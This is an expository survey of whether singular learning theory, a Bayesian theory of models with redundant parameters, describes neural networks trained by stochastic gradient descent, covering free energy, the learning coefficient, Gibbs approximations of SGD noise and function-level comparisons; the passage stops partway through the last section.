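# Whether a Bayesian theory describes neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent

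## What does the Bayesian theory claim, and how does training differ from it?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian inference behaves, given plenty of data, in models where many different parameter settings make exactly the same predictions. Neural networks and most models with hidden variables are of this kind. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory with students and collaborators over more than two decades. Susan Wei, Daniel Murfet and colleagues at the University of Melbourne began applying it to deep learning around 2020, and from 2023 some AI safety researchers began using it to study how structure forms inside a network during training.

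The theorems are about Bayesian inference, but engineers almost always train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants, which adjusts a single set of parameters in small steps and never computes a probability distribution over them. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls it "a central open question" whether the theory's geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent reaches.

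### Two procedures, one loss

Both procedures start from a model, which assigns a probability $p(y \mid x, w)$ to an output $y$ given an input $x$ and parameters $w$ (for a network, its weights). Given $n$ training examples, the likelihood of $w$ is the product of the probabilities that it assigns to the observed outputs. The loss is minus the logarithm of that product, averaged over the examples:

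$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The likelihood is therefore $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, so low loss means high likelihood. We write $L(w)$ for the average loss on an unlimited supply of new examples from the same source.

A Bayesian adds a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over parameters chosen before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood. Rescaled to sum to one, the product is the posterior:

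$$p(w \mid D_n) = \frac{\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}}{Z_n}, \qquad Z_n = \int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw.$$

The outcome of learning is this whole distribution. Bayesian prediction averages the outputs of all parameters, weighted by the posterior. A tempered posterior replaces the likelihood with $e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and $\beta = \infty$ gives maximum likelihood, where only the best-fitting parameters keep any weight (Watanabe, 2024, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*). Values above one (cold) sharpen the posterior, and values below one (warm) flatten it toward the prior.

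The free energy is $F_n = -\log Z_n$. Since $Z_n$ is the probability the model assigns to the data, averaged over the prior, low free energy means that the model and its prior together predicted the data well. The same integral taken over a region $A$ of parameter space gives that region's free energy $F_n(A)$, and the posterior probability of $A$ is then $e^{-(F_n(A)-F_n)}$. By definition, then, the posterior concentrates in regions of low free energy, but the claim that SGD also favors such regions is a hypothesis.

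SGD holds one parameter vector at a time. From a random starting point, each step draws a batch of $B$ examples, computes the gradient of their average loss, and moves a short way against it:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,\bigl(\nabla L_n(w_k) + \xi_k\bigr).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\xi_k$ is the gradient noise, the difference between the gradient on the batch and the gradient on all the data. Larger batches reduce this noise. The procedure involves no integral and no explicit prior. The engineer eventually stops training and keeps the last $w$.

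### Redundant parameters and the volume law

Take about the smallest network possible, with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity. It predicts $abx$ from the input $x$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ changes nothing, so no amount of data can pin down more than the product $ab$. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predicted distribution changes as the parameters move, is invertible. Otherwise the model is singular. In the example the matrix is proportional to

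$$\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is zero at every parameter. The same holds in networks that people actually use. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, showed that for feedforward networks of ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

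Suppose the true output is pure noise, so the best prediction is zero. Then the optimal parameters are those with $ab = 0$, which form two lines crossing at the origin. Textbook statistics approximates the loss near its minimum by a quadratic bowl and the posterior by a Gaussian. These approximations fail here because they assume a single best parameter setting, and this loss is at its minimum everywhere on both lines.

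Watanabe's way round this is to measure volume. Let $K(w) = L(w) - L(w_0)$ be the excess loss over the best achievable, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the parameters with $K(w) \le \varepsilon$. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives the law

$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)^{m-1} \qquad (\varepsilon \to 0).$$

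The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is the multiplicity. Algebraic geometers call $\lambda$ the real log canonical threshold. A smaller $\lambda$ means that nearly optimal parameters are more plentiful.

Levine works two losses that show what the numbers mean. For $K(w) = w^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, the condition $w^2 \le \varepsilon$ picks out an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. So $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$, the regular answer for one parameter. For $K(a,b) = a^2b^2$ on the square, which is the little network's excess loss once the inputs are suitably scaled, the condition is $|ab| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The region hugs the two axes, and integrating gives an area of

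$$4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\Bigl(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1/\varepsilon)\Bigr).$$

The exponent is still $1/2$ and the area now includes one logarithm, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. For a regular model with two parameters, such as $K = a^2 + b^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the cross-shaped region has about 700 times the area of the disc.

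In a regular model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda = d/2$. In a singular model $\lambda$ is typically smaller, so Murfet and colleagues interpret $2\lambda$ as the effective number of parameters. If the excess loss near a solution is a sum of $d'$ squares and the other directions are perfectly flat, then $\lambda = d'/2$, and $2\lambda$ counts the directions that affect the loss. In general, $2\lambda$ need not be a whole number. Making a valley steeper in the directions where it already curves changes the constant $c$ but not $\lambda$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ therefore differs from the "flatness" that much of the deep-learning literature measures by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

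The same exponent, computed in a neighbourhood of one solution, is called the local learning coefficient (LLC). At a typical point on one arm of the cross, the local values are $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$, while at the crossing $\lambda$ is still $1/2$ but $m$ is 2.

### The free-energy formula

Watanabe's central theorem gives the free energy for large $n$:

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + R_n + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n,$$

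where $w_0$ is a best parameter and the remainder $R_n$ stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. A rough argument shows where the terms come from. After $n$ examples the likelihood has all but eliminated parameters whose excess loss is much above $1/n$. The survivors have prior probability of about $V(1/n)$, which by the volume law is of order $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$. The hard part of the proof is to control the random difference between $L_n$ and $L$ near the singularities, where Watanabe uses a theorem of Hironaka's to change coordinates until the excess loss becomes a product of even powers.

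The theorem needs independent examples, a closed and bounded parameter set, a prior that is smooth and positive at the best parameters, and a loss $L$ that is analytic (a convergent power series describes it near each point). It also needs "relatively finite variance": the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between $w_0$ and $w$ must be at most a constant times its mean. This condition holds whenever some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly. It may fail for a singular model that cannot do so, and the free energy then behaves differently. Real networks may not meet all of the theorem's conditions. For example, ReLU units put kinks in the loss, where it is not analytic. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports that even a toy network's loss was not analytic at some of the critical points studied.

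A law for prediction goes with the formula. At $\beta = 1$ the Bayesian's predicted probability for the next example is $Z_{n+1}/Z_n$, so the expected loss on it is the growth of the free energy from $n$ to $n+1$. The term $\lambda \log n$ grows by about $\lambda/n$. Hence, when the model can represent the truth,

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

where $G_n$, the Bayes generalization error, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) from the true distribution to the posterior-averaged prediction. The simplicity is special to $\beta = 1$. At other temperatures Watanabe's expression is $\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\frac{\lambda-\nu}{\beta} + \nu\bigr)$, and it contains a second constant $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, which reflects how much the log-likelihoods vary across the posterior.

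The formula also accounts for the pull toward degeneracy that makes the theory interesting to people who study deep learning. Apply it to two separate regions $A$ and $B$, each containing parameters that reproduce the truth exactly. The loss terms are identical and cancel, and with equal multiplicities

$$\frac{P(A \mid D_n)}{P(B \mid D_n)} \approx C\,n^{\lambda_B - \lambda_A}.$$

If $\lambda_A$ is less than $\lambda_B$ by $1/2$, the ratio of $A$'s posterior probability to $B$'s grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. At a million examples, this is a factor of 1,000, up to a constant. Both regions contain parameters that fit perfectly, but $A$ is favored because it contains more parameters that fit nearly perfectly.

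The argument requires the two regions to make the same predictions at their best points. Two solutions could have the same average loss and still disagree on individual inputs. Random variation in the sample would then separate their values of $nL_n$ by an amount of order $\sqrt{n}$, which is much larger than $\lambda\log n$ when $n$ is large. If the average losses differ at all, the difference is multiplied by $n$ and eventually outweighs the $\lambda\log n$ term. Before that, a worse-fitting region with a smaller $\lambda$ can hold most of the posterior, and as $n$ grows the posterior jumps from it to a better-fitting, less degenerate one. Chen and colleagues call this internal model selection.

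### Where training departs from the theory

SGD ends near one low-loss point, while a posterior spreads probability over all of them. The results can be far apart, as the small network shows. Gradient descent on the loss $a^2b^2$, with very small steps and no noise, keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant, so the starting point alone determines where a run ends. A run that starts at $(0.8, 0.3)$ ends at about $(0.74, 0)$, on one arm of the cross. The posterior instead concentrates around the crossing as $n$ grows, because the multiplicity is higher there. With batches and finite steps, each step multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - \eta^2 s^2$, where $s$ is the batch average of prediction error times input. This moves the endpoint toward the crossing, but the effect is only second order in the learning rate.

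In this example every endpoint is optimal, but in larger networks training can also get stuck in a poor local minimum. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes the difficulty as one of the order of limits. Taking the noise to zero before the training time goes to infinity gives the point where gradient descent stops. Taking the limits in the opposite order gives the cold limit of the posterior, which cannot get stuck, and the two results may differ. Under a well-known approximation, SGD does sample from a tempered posterior, but this requires small steps and well-behaved noise. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) objects that the usual gradient-noise models also assume quadratic minima, which degenerate networks lack.

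"Learning" also means different things in the theory and in training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), as in the theory generally, Bayesian learning is the change in the posterior as the number of examples $n$ increases. In a training run, the dataset is usually fixed and the number of steps increases. People who compare the two often treat training time as if it were sample size. Murfet, interviewed in Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, said that this substitution has no rigorous justification at present and serves as a source of predictions to test.

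It is also unclear how large $n$ has to be for the formula to be accurate. At a million examples, $\log n$ is about 14 and $\log\log n$ about 2.6, so a constant term of a few units can easily determine which region has more posterior mass. The formula doesn't specify this term, which includes the prior's contribution. Murfet told Filan that in the toy model of Chen and colleagues, the constant was not negligible at the sample sizes in their experiments. Convergence can be slow even in two dimensions. For the loss $a^2b^2$ with a uniform prior on the square, ignoring sampling noise, the posterior puts about 42 percent of its mass within 0.1 of the origin in both coordinates at a million examples, and about 69 percent at a trillion. Watanabe grants that for a deep network even a huge sample is far from infinite. The critic Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian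 learning* that in high-dimensional networks the error at finite data could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. Researchers have started to work on finite-sample bounds, for instance in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026).

Finally, the $\lambda/n$ law describes an average over the posterior, but an engineer deploys one network. The difference matters to leading order in singular models, though not in regular ones. Murfet and colleagues quote the result that a single best-fit estimate in a singular model has expected error $C/n$, where $C$ comes from the maximum of a random process over the optimal set and is generally larger than $\lambda$. The best-fit estimate uses the freedom along the degenerate set to fit noise, and Watanabe shows that the resulting drop in training loss is matched, to leading order, by an equal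 rise in true loss. Murfet and colleagues saw some of this difference in very small networks, where averaging over posterior samples of just the last layer or two improved on the single trained network. They also conceded that the full average is intractable, which limits the law's practical use. A trained network's test error is closer to the error of one random draw from the posterior, which depends on $\nu$ as well as $\lambda$, but even that comparison assumes that SGD's endpoints resemble posterior draws.

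### Three claims

People who say that singular learning theory "applies" to SGD may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The strongest claim is that SGD reaches solutions about as often as sampling from the posterior would. Its main defenders come from outside singular learning theory. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits the training set $S$ perfectly. $P_{\mathrm{B}}(f \mid S)$ is the probability of getting $f$ by drawing parameters at random and keeping only draws that fit $S$. $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f \mid S)$ is the probability that a training run from random initial weights ends at $f$. The two were closely correlated, with second-order differences that depend on settings such as batch size, and the paper concludes that the network's architecture supplies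 most of the bias toward simple functions. The claim has opponents, since a large literature attributes that bias to SGD itself. The claim is also only about functions, and the paper identifies each $f$ by its labels on a test set. Every point of the cross in the little network computes the same function, so this comparison could not distinguish the crossing from the end of an arm.

A weaker version is that SGD ends up in regions of low free energy, whatever the exact frequencies. An optimizer that always went to the single best region would satisfy this, though it would sample the posterior very badly. If this version is right, training should tend toward solutions with a smaller learning coefficient $\lambda$ among those that are equally good. Watanabe does not go this far, since he claims the benefits of singularities on the condition that the learner uses Bayesian inference. Wei and Murfet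 came closer in a 2023 paper with Chen and Lau, where they conjectured that Bayesian transitions underlie the sudden transitions seen during training. They also stated that no *necessary* relation connects the two, and they knew of a transition in their toy model's posterior that they had never seen SGD make. Critics challenge the link between SGD and the posterior most strongly. In the discussion of Joar Skalse's post *my criticism of singular learning theory*, which questions the theory's account of generalization, even a reply defending the theory treats the step from the Bayesian error to ordinary test error as "presuming some relation between the Bayesian posterior and SGD".

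If both of those fail, there is still a claim about geometry, which is that the posterior and SGD operate on the same loss surface and its singular points shape both. Chen and colleagues argue for this on the grounds that the theory ties the posterior's phases to singularities of the loss, and that in nonlinear dynamics the critical points of a potential govern where trajectories linger. On this view the learning coefficient measures the surface around a trained network, and is worth measuring whether or not SGD samples from the posterior. Murfet made that case to Filan, saying that the LLC has a sensible meaning in terms of how the loss responds to changes in the weights. Much current work takes this approach. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, takes a parameter $w^*$ from a training run, places a Gaussian prior around it, and samples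 from the resulting "local Bayesian model" to study the network at that point. The geometric claim is more modest and predicts much less. For the little network, it implies that both procedures finish somewhere on the cross, but not where.

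## When does SGD sample from a posterior?

SGD samples from a tempered posterior if its gradient noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every direction and the same at all parameter values, if its steps are very small, and if it runs long enough that its starting point no longer matters. The argument comes from physics, where it describes a particle that moves downhill while being randomly kicked. Neural network training violates all of these conditions to some degree, and a few of them badly.

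### From batch noise to a Gibbs distribution

Let $C(w)$ be the covariance matrix of single-example gradients at $w$. A batch averages $B$ of these gradients, so if the examples are independent draws, the gradient noise $\xi$ has mean zero and covariance $C(w)/B$. For large $B$, $\xi$ is roughly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, provided a few extreme examples don't dominate the average.

Next, treat the steps as continuous motion, with time advancing by $\eta$ at each step. In one step the gradient moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L_n$, and the noise adds a random displacement with covariance $\eta^2 C/B$, which is $(\eta/B)\,C$ per unit of time. The continuous process with the same drift and the same noise is the stochastic differential equation

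$$dw = -\nabla L_n(w)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta/B}\;C(w)^{1/2}\,dW_t,$$

where $W_t$ is Brownian motion. Now imagine a very large number of runs, with density $\rho(w,t)$ at $w$. The gradient carries the runs downhill while the noise spreads them out, and the Fokker–Planck equation adds up the two effects:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\Bigl(\rho\,\nabla L_n + \frac{\eta}{2B}\,\nabla\cdot(C\rho)\Bigr).$$

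Finally, suppose that the noise is isotropic and constant, so that $C(w) = \sigma^2 I$ for every $w$. The bracket becomes $\rho\nabla L_n + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}\nabla\rho$, which is the net flow of runs with its sign reversed. The density stops changing when this flow is zero everywhere, and solving for $\rho$ gives the Gibbs distribution

$$\rho(w) \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{2B}{\eta\sigma^2}\,L_n(w)\Bigr).$$

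The temperature is $\eta\sigma^2/2B$, so doubling the learning rate has the same effect as halving the batch size. The distribution is a tempered posterior with a flat prior and inverse temperature $\beta = 2B/(\eta\sigma^2 n)$. Adding a weight penalty to the loss would act as a non-flat prior. With $\eta = 0.1$, $B = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the factor multiplying the loss is 2,000. If the training set has 50,000 examples, then $\beta = 0.04$, and SGD spreads out about as much as an ordinary posterior given only 2,000 examples.

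The derivation doesn't assume a quadratic loss or a single best parameter. If real gradient noise were isotropic and constant, the volume law would apply directly, with $2B/\eta\sigma^2$ in place of $n$. Among regions with equal loss, SGD run to equilibrium would then favor those with a small learning coefficient.

Smith and Le (2017) made essentially this argument in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They showed that Langevin dynamics at the right temperature ends in a given basin with probability proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is the basin's free energy. They acknowledged that batch noise is neither isotropic nor constant, but proposed that it has a similar effect. To test this, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch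 size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude.

These experiments are good evidence that $\eta/B$ controls the strength of the noise. They are much weaker evidence for the Gibbs distribution. Whatever $C(w)$ is, the stochastic differential equation depends on the learning rate and batch size only through $\eta/B$, so it predicts the same scaling even when the long-run distribution is nothing like a posterior. Smith and Le were also surprised to find that an explicit penalty on the weights removed much of the advantage of small batches.

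### Tuning SGD to match a posterior

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, wanted to use SGD as a cheap sampler. They hold the learning rate constant, let the parameters rattle around one minimum, and choose the settings so that the rattling resembles the posterior there. They make four assumptions:

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian.
2. Its covariance $C$ is constant over the region that the parameters visit.
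3. The stochastic differential equation approximates the discrete steps well.
4. The loss in that region is quadratic, $\frac{1}{2}w^\top A w$, with a Hessian $A$ whose eigenvalues are all positive.

They also need $C$ to have full rank, but they don't need it to be isotropic. Under these assumptions the long-run distribution is a Gaussian whose covariance $\Sigma$ solves

$$A\Sigma + \Sigma A = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C.$$

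The posterior near the same minimum is a Gaussian with covariance $A^{-1}/n$. Substituting this for $\Sigma$ turns the left-hand side into $\frac{2}{n}I$, so plain SGD reproduces the posterior exactly only if $C$ is a multiple of the identity and $\eta/B$ has the right value. For any other $C$, Mandt and colleagues show that the learning rate $\eta^* = 2Bd/(n\,\mathrm{Tr}\,C)$ minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

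Multiplying every batch gradient by the matrix $\frac{2B}{n}C^{-1}$ also gives an exact match, by shortening the steps in noisy directions and lengthening them in less noisy ones. This is impractical for a network because $C$ has a row and a column for every weight. Momentum doesn't help, because it changes the size of $\Sigma$ but not its shape. SGLD instead adds isotropic noise to outweigh the batch noise. This works in the limit of small steps, but Mandt and colleagues find that at a constant step size SGLD still overestimates the posterior's spread.

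In their experiments, the predicted covariance closely matched the measured one for linear regression on a wine-quality dataset. But linear regression has a quadratic loss everywhere, so the fourth assumption was guaranteed to hold.

### A quadratic example

For a network trained by maximum likelihood, a natural guess is that $C \approx A$ when the network predicts well. This is because, if the examples came from the model's own predicted distribution, the covariance of the single-example gradients would equal the expected Hessian, an identity due to Fisher. Schmid and Murray (2026) derive this approximation in *Stochastic learning flow* and point out an exception when the targets contain no randomness and the network fits them perfectly, in which case the gradient noise is zero.

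Take $C = A$. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the gradient noise has variance $h/B$, and the equation for $\Sigma$ reduces to $2h\Sigma = \eta h/B$. The curvature cancels, so SGD's variance is $\eta/2B$ in every curved direction. The posterior variance is $1/(nh)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $B = 100$ and $n = 50{,}000$:

| Curvature $h$ | Posterior variance | SGD variance | SGD variance divided by posterior variance |
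|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000002 | 0.0005 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |

SGD's distribution is far broader than the posterior in the stiff direction and narrower in the flat one. The variances agree only at $h = 2B/(\eta n) = 0.04$. Changing the temperature can't fix both directions, since matching the stiff one takes $\beta = 0.004$ and matching the flat one takes $\beta = 4$. The optimal learning rate doesn't help much either. If these are the only two directions, the formula of Mandt and colleagues gives $\eta^* \approx 0.0008$, at which SGD's variance is twice the posterior's in the stiff direction and about 1/500 of it in the flat one.

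The mismatch matters in particular for the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which does not depend on sharpness. Under the posterior, each curved direction adds $\frac{1}{2}h \cdot \frac{1}{nh} = \frac{1}{2n}$ to the average excess loss, whatever its curvature $h$. Under SGD it adds $\eta h/4B$, so the total is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, and SGD's equilibrium loss therefore depends on sharpness.

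In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) found the same equal spread in a language model with 6.6 million parameters. They started 50 independent SGD runs from one trained network and measured how far the runs spread along the 20 sharpest directions. The variance levelled off at roughly the same value regardless of curvature, whereas the posterior's variance would have fallen as $1/h$. That value rose in proportion to the learning rate.

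### Anisotropic noise and circulating currents

The gradient noise in real networks is extremely anisotropic. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017, *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*) measured the gradient covariance in small image classifiers and found that its rank was between 0.3 and 2 percent of the number of weights, so almost every direction in parameter space receives practically no noise.

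They then asked what SGD minimizes under such noise. Assume that the Fokker–Planck equation has a unique steady state $\rho^{ss}$, let $T = \eta/2B$, and define a potential $\Phi$ by $\rho^{ss} \propto e^{-\Phi/T}$. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that the distribution of runs evolves so as to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\Phi] - T\,H(\rho),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. This has the form of variational inference, the standard method for approximating a posterior by optimization, except that $\Phi$ stands where the loss should be. The two coincide, up to scale, only if the noise is isotropic. In the quadratic example the loss is a thousand times more curved in one direction than in the other, but SGD's variance is the same in both, so $\Phi = \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$, a perfectly round bowl.

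The quadratic example is still simple in one respect, because the noise and the Hessian share the same axes. When the axes differ, the gradient no longer balances the noise point by point. A part of it is left over,

$$j = -\nabla L_n + C\,\nabla\Phi - T\,\nabla\cdot C,$$

and it drives a current around the contours of $\Phi$. The density of runs is then constant in time even though the individual runs keep circulating, like water in a steady whirlpool. The most probable parameters need not be critical points of the loss at all. This part of the theory rests on a further assumption, that $j$ has zero divergence, which Chaudhari and Soatto justify by analogy with thermodynamics.

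Their evidence for the currents is less convincing than their evidence for the anisotropy. They trained a small network for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) and found slow periodic components and very long-lasting correlations in the weights' motion. Long correlations could also come from slow relaxation along flat directions, without any circulation. Their two-dimensional illustration, in which the parameters circle a saddle point, uses a hand-chosen force field that is not the gradient of any loss. However, the mismatch between $\Phi$ and the loss doesn't depend on the currents, and it is enough to break the correspondence with the posterior.

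### Noise that varies, and heavy tails

Chaudhari and Soatto considered the noise to be nearly constant during training, since the eigenvalues of $C$ looked almost identical 20, 40 and 100 percent of the way through. But matrices with equal eigenvalues can still differ, because the noisy directions could rotate. In other experiments, the noise variance rose and fell in proportion to the loss, a result that Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues build on in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024). With noise of this kind, how hard it is to escape from a minimum depends on the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself. The noise can also disappear at some degenerate points.

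Many networks contain normalization layers, which give an especially clear example of noise that varies with the weights. These layers make the output independent of the overall scale of the weights before them, so halving those weights doubles their gradients and quadruples the noise covariance. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) analyzes this effect in SGD with weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. The noise increases the norm of the weights and weight decay reduces it, until the norm settles at a value proportional to the fourth root of the ratio of learning rate to decay strength. Since the noise depends on this norm, its strength is partly a result of training.

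Smith and Le checked the Gaussian assumption for one weight of an untrained network. Its single-example gradients had a two-peaked distribution, but averages over batches of 30 were close to Gaussian, with a slight skew. Even with near-Gaussian gradients, the parameters can still develop heavy tails. Each batch has its own Hessian as well as its own gradient, so SGD repeatedly multiplies deviations by random factors, and products of random factors tend to produce power-law distributions. Schmid and Murray studied ensembles of small networks, with at most a few thousand parameters, that learned to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1. A theory that tracks only the mean and covariance of the parameters predicted the total variance to within 10 percent at low and moderate noise. It failed at smaller batch sizes, as the distribution of losses across the ensemble developed heavy tails.

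### Finite steps

For a quadratic loss there is no need for the continuous approximation. If the noise variance is $s^2$, one step turns the variance $V$ into $(1-\eta h)^2 V + \eta^2 s^2$, and setting the two equal gives

$$V = \frac{\eta s^2}{h\,(2-\eta h)}.$$

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) proves that SGD with Gaussian noise converges to a Gaussian with exactly this variance. In the stiff direction of the example, where $\eta h = 1$, the true variance is 0.001, twice the continuous-time value, so SGD is 500 times too broad instead of 250. In the flat direction the correction is negligible. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) notes that even with isotropic noise the covariance differs from the Gibbs value by a factor of $1/(1-\eta h/2)$, and that a proof about SGD has to allow for this bias.

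At $\eta h = 2$ the variance becomes infinite. The stochastic differential equation has no such threshold, and Schmid and Murray stress that networks often train near $\eta h = 2$. Batch-to-batch changes in curvature make the problem worse. Suppose the stiff direction has curvature 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 12 across batches. Ignashin and colleagues derive a formula by which the continuous approximation still predicts a finite long-run variance at $\eta = 0.1$, while the variance of SGD grows exponentially. The approximation fails because it keeps the part of the second-order term that comes from the noise but drops a comparably large part that comes from the squared mean gradient.

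### Degenerate minima and the time to equilibrate

The fourth assumption of Mandt and colleagues excludes singular models. If $h = 0$ in some direction, the equation for $\Sigma$ has either no solution or many. The Gibbs derivation allows degeneracy in principle, but proofs for discrete SGD are difficult even in simple cases. *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) considers a general convex loss with a single parameter and noise of constant strength. It argues that the parameter's suitably rescaled deviations from the minimum approach a Gibbs distribution as the step size shrinks. The argument relies on moment bounds and a regularity condition that remain conjectures.

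The influence of SGD's starting point also fades more slowly along flatter directions, taking about $1/(\eta h)$ steps along a direction of curvature $h$. In the quadratic example, with 500 steps to an epoch, this is 1,000 steps (two epochs) for $h = 0.01$ and a million steps (2,000 epochs) for $h = 0.00001$. In experiments by Ignashin and colleagues, the variance leveled off along sharp directions but kept growing along nearly flat ones for as long as they measured it.

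Moving between separate minima can take far longer, since the waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the temperature. Mandt and colleagues rely on this to keep SGD near one minimum. But it is a serious obstacle to the claim that SGD reaches different minima with the probabilities a posterior would assign them. Azizian and colleagues explain that it also undermines the usual proof strategy. As $\eta$ shrinks, the stochastic differential equation approximates SGD more closely over any fixed period, but the time needed to reach equilibrium grows exponentially in $1/\eta$, so the accumulated error bounds become useless.

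Azizian and colleagues analyze the discrete steps directly instead of using the differential equation. They prove that for small $\eta$ the long-run share of time that SGD spends near a connected set $i$ of critical points is roughly $e^{-E_i/\eta}$, up to normalization. The energy $E_i$ depends on how difficult it is for the noise to move SGD from one set to another, and the set with the lowest energy need not contain the global minimum of the loss. For isotropic Gaussian noise of constant variance, $E_i$ is proportional to the loss, which proves the classical Gibbs weights for discrete SGD. The theorem requires noise in every direction at every point, which is doubtful for real networks because $C$ has low rank.

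Even where it applies, the theorem is too coarse to show whether SGD spends more time near minima with a smaller learning coefficient $\lambda$. It determines, up to a small error, $\eta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the long-run shares of time spent near two minima. A bias toward the smaller $\lambda$ would multiply that ratio by a power of $1/\eta$. This would change the quantity in the theorem only by a multiple of $\eta\log(1/\eta)$, which goes to zero with $\eta$. The theorem would hold whether SGD spent a thousand times longer near one of two equally good minima or divided its time evenly between them.

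## Do trained networks compute the functions a posterior sample would?

SGD and posterior sampling could produce matching distributions over functions even if their distributions over parameters are very different. People who argue that SGD resembles posterior sampling therefore usually compare the functions that networks compute rather than their parameters.

### How unevenly parameters map to functions

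Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, began with untrained networks. Their smallest one had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output, and it could compute almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions of seven bits. They drew its weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up. The probability of the $r$-th most common function closely followed

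$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}}.$$

Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1 percent. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. The law is extrapolated for the rarest functions, since no sample could include them. The common functions were simple, as judged by a standard compression measure that gave them short descriptions.

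These probabilities form a prior over functions. Conditioning on zero training error discards every function that gets a training label wrong and rescales the rest, so the posterior inherits the prior's bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues used this to bound the average test error $\varepsilon$ of a posterior draw. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n-1},$$

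where $P(S)$ is the prior probability of getting all the training labels right. The term $\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}$ is a free energy, for a likelihood that equals one if every label is right and zero otherwise. To apply the bound to ordinary training, they had to assume that SGD samples the zero-error region almost uniformly.

### Counting what training finds

Mingard and colleagues tested that assumption by training the same network up to a million times. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. Each run stopped after the first epoch in which the network made no training errors. They represented the function $f$ that the network had learned by its labels on 100 test images, a string of 100 bits, and estimated $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f \mid S)$ as the fraction of runs that produced that string.

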